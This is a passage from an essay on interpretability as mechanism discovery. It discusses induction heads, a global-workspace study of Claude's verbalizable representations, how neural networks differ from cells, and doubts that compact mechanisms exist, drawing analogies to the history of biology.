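- *Attention patterns.* Some attention heads, called induction heads, continue repeated sequences. If a text has mentioned Ada Lovelace and the model has just read "Ada" again, the head looks back at what followed "Ada" the first time and raises the score of "Lovelace".
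- *Behaviour.* Models get better at predicting a text as they read on, including texts unlike anything in their training.

An induction head normally needs another attention head in an earlier layer to mark each word with the word before it. When the current word is "Ada", the induction head can then search for an earlier word marked "Ada". Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads are the main source of in-context learning.

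The proposal led to predictions about behaviour. A one-layer network has no earlier layer to contain the partner, so it should not show the sudden improvement, and it did not. When the researchers altered the attention so that a single layer could form induction heads, one-layer networks also improved suddenly. Behaviour also guided the search for the mechanism. The bump in the loss curve indicated when in training to look for induction heads, and they formed during that period.

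This resembles Bridges's work on flies, because a change in the mechanism and a change in the behaviour appeared together in the same networks. The relation is causal, which is one of the kinds Darden and Maull list, and researchers could not have found it from loss curves or attention patterns alone. It is less clear that two fields were involved. A single team with a shared vocabulary used both techniques, so the case may be closer to an intrafield theory that combines several methods. Removing heads supported the causal claim in small models, but for the largest ones Olsson and colleagues had mainly correlations.

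Work from 2025 limits the claim. Kayo Yin and Jacob Steinhardt compared induction heads with heads that carry a summary of the task illustrated by a prompt's examples. In 12 language models, removing the task-summary heads impaired learning from examples more than removing induction heads did, especially in the larger models. Many of the task-summary heads had been induction heads earlier in training. Sheridan Feucht and colleagues found separate heads that copy whole words by meaning. Without the ordinary induction heads, models paraphrased text that they would otherwise have copied word for word.

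Part of the disagreement comes from what the researchers measured. Olsson and colleagues measured how well models predict tokens late in a text, while Yin and Steinhardt measured accuracy on tasks. "In-context learning" may cover several phenomena, as Sullivan suspected of LTP. If so, the mechanism Olsson and colleagues proposed in 2022 could explain how models handle repeated sequences but not in-context learning in general.

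### A workspace from cognitive science

The second candidate clearly involves two fields. According to global workspace theory, the brain has many specialized processors, and a person becomes conscious of information when it enters a shared workspace that many of these processors can use. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache developed one version of the theory with Jean-Pierre Changeux, who also co-wrote the 1965 paper on allosteric proteins. Anthropic's *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* says that this version inspired much of the company's study.

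In that study, Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for representations with five properties that cognitive scientists attribute to consciously accessible information:

1. People can report it.
2. They can bring it to mind and dismiss it deliberately.
3. They use it to reason step by step.
4. They can apply it to many different tasks.
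5. It makes up a small part of everything the brain processes.

To find reportable representations, Gurnee and colleagues calculated how a small change in a layer's activations affects the score of every word the model might produce, now or later. They averaged this effect over a thousand texts:

J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

Here h is the activation vector at the chosen layer, and h_final is the one from which the model computes its next word. The average matters because a direction may promote a word in one context by accident. Multiplying a new activation vector by J and converting the result into word scores gives a list of the words that the vector makes the model more likely to produce. When the researchers asked Claude to count to five while introspecting, the list included "halfway" and "done", which appear in neither the prompt nor the answer.

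Gurnee and colleagues selected these representations for the first property only, and they report that the other four also hold. When they suppressed the representations, the model still wrote fluently but struggled with more complex reasoning. The case resembles Wimsatt's argument about genes and chromosomes, in which a few known correspondences led biologists to expect others.

The researchers also tested a less obvious prediction, that if the model reasons with representations of things it might say, training it on what it would say should change what it does. They trained a model to state ethical principles whenever someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour improved even without interruptions, and removing the new representations largely reversed the improvement.

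So far, most of the predictions have run from cognitive science to language models. The two fields have had some direct exchange. The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache say in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026) that Anthropic's report was still changing while they wrote, partly in response to their questions. But the report's experiments were on language models. A prediction in the other direction would have to be about people, for example that rehearsing what they would say if interrupted changes how they act.

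None of Darden and Maull's four relations holds between Claude's workspace and the brain's either. Claude's representations are not in a brain, and they don't cause anything there. The researchers took a mechanism schema from one field and filled it in with the parts of another kind of system, which is Darden's strategy of schema instantiation. They found only some of the expected parts. A transformer has no obviously separate input processors, and it produces each word in a single pass through its layers, without the loops the theory describes in the brain. Gurnee and colleagues also could not tell whether information enters the model's workspace as abruptly as it is supposed to in people. The study therefore supports reading interpretability as mechanism discovery, but it is not an interfield theory.

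### How networks differ from cells

Geiger and colleagues point out that networks are closed systems in which researchers can observe and control everything. Researchers can also repeat a run exactly and undo any intervention. Biologists had no such access to the lac repressor, which took years to isolate.

On the other hand, biologists could often see the parts they were trying to explain. Lindsey and colleagues (2025) compare features to cells as basic building blocks but warn against taking this too literally, because cells are well defined while the definition of a feature is still fuzzy and changes with the tools. A network's design determines its neurons and attention heads, including those that become induction heads, but not which directions count as parts, so researchers have to choose.

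This also affects how strong the evidence is. Cytologists had described chromosomes independently of the results of crosses, whereas interpretability researchers usually find features by training a tool on the same activations they want to explain. If the features then fit the model's behaviour, that is partly because the tool was trained to find features that would. Interventions on the original model partly compensate for this, but the parasite features show that interventions can also mislead.

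Organisms and neural networks also differ in their history. Sutton could expect to learn something about other animals from meiosis in one grasshopper, because they have common ancestors. Networks that start from different random weights have no common ancestor, so any similarity between their mechanisms has to come from their design and training. But researchers can train many networks and check whether the same mechanisms appear, while biologists cannot rerun evolution in this way.

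### Whether compact mechanisms exist

All of this work assumes that researchers can describe what a network does in far fewer terms than it has weights. In 2019 Timothy Lillicrap and Konrad Kording questioned that assumption. A programmer can use under a hundred lines of code to write a network that learns to recognize objects, but the trained network stores what it has learned about many objects in millions of weights. They argued that the code is much easier to understand than the trained network, and that a brain's learning and development may likewise be easier to understand than the resulting brain. On this view, the best explanation of a network would describe how training produced it, and there might be no short account of its parts.

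In 2025 Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott made a related criticism of interpretability, arguing that people may never be able to compress a huge model into an explanation they can grasp. Federico Adolfi and colleagues have shown that many versions of the search for circuits are intractable in the worst case, which limits our ability to find mechanisms but leaves open whether they exist.

These critics would expect the failures of circuit tracing, but an immature method would also produce them. Networks trained on modular addition show that some trained networks have a compact mechanism, although researchers chose that task because it was simple and mathematical.

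For the networks that pick the largest of four numbers, Gross and colleagues made a rough count of how many numbers a proof still has to take from the network after using everything known about its mechanism. A complete table of the network's scores has 64⁵, or about a billion, entries. The shortest proofs need roughly 4,000 to 8,000 numbers, and the network has only 8,320 weights. So although what the mechanism does can be described in one sentence, these proofs need at least about half as many numbers as the network has weights, and they still guarantee much less than its real accuracy.
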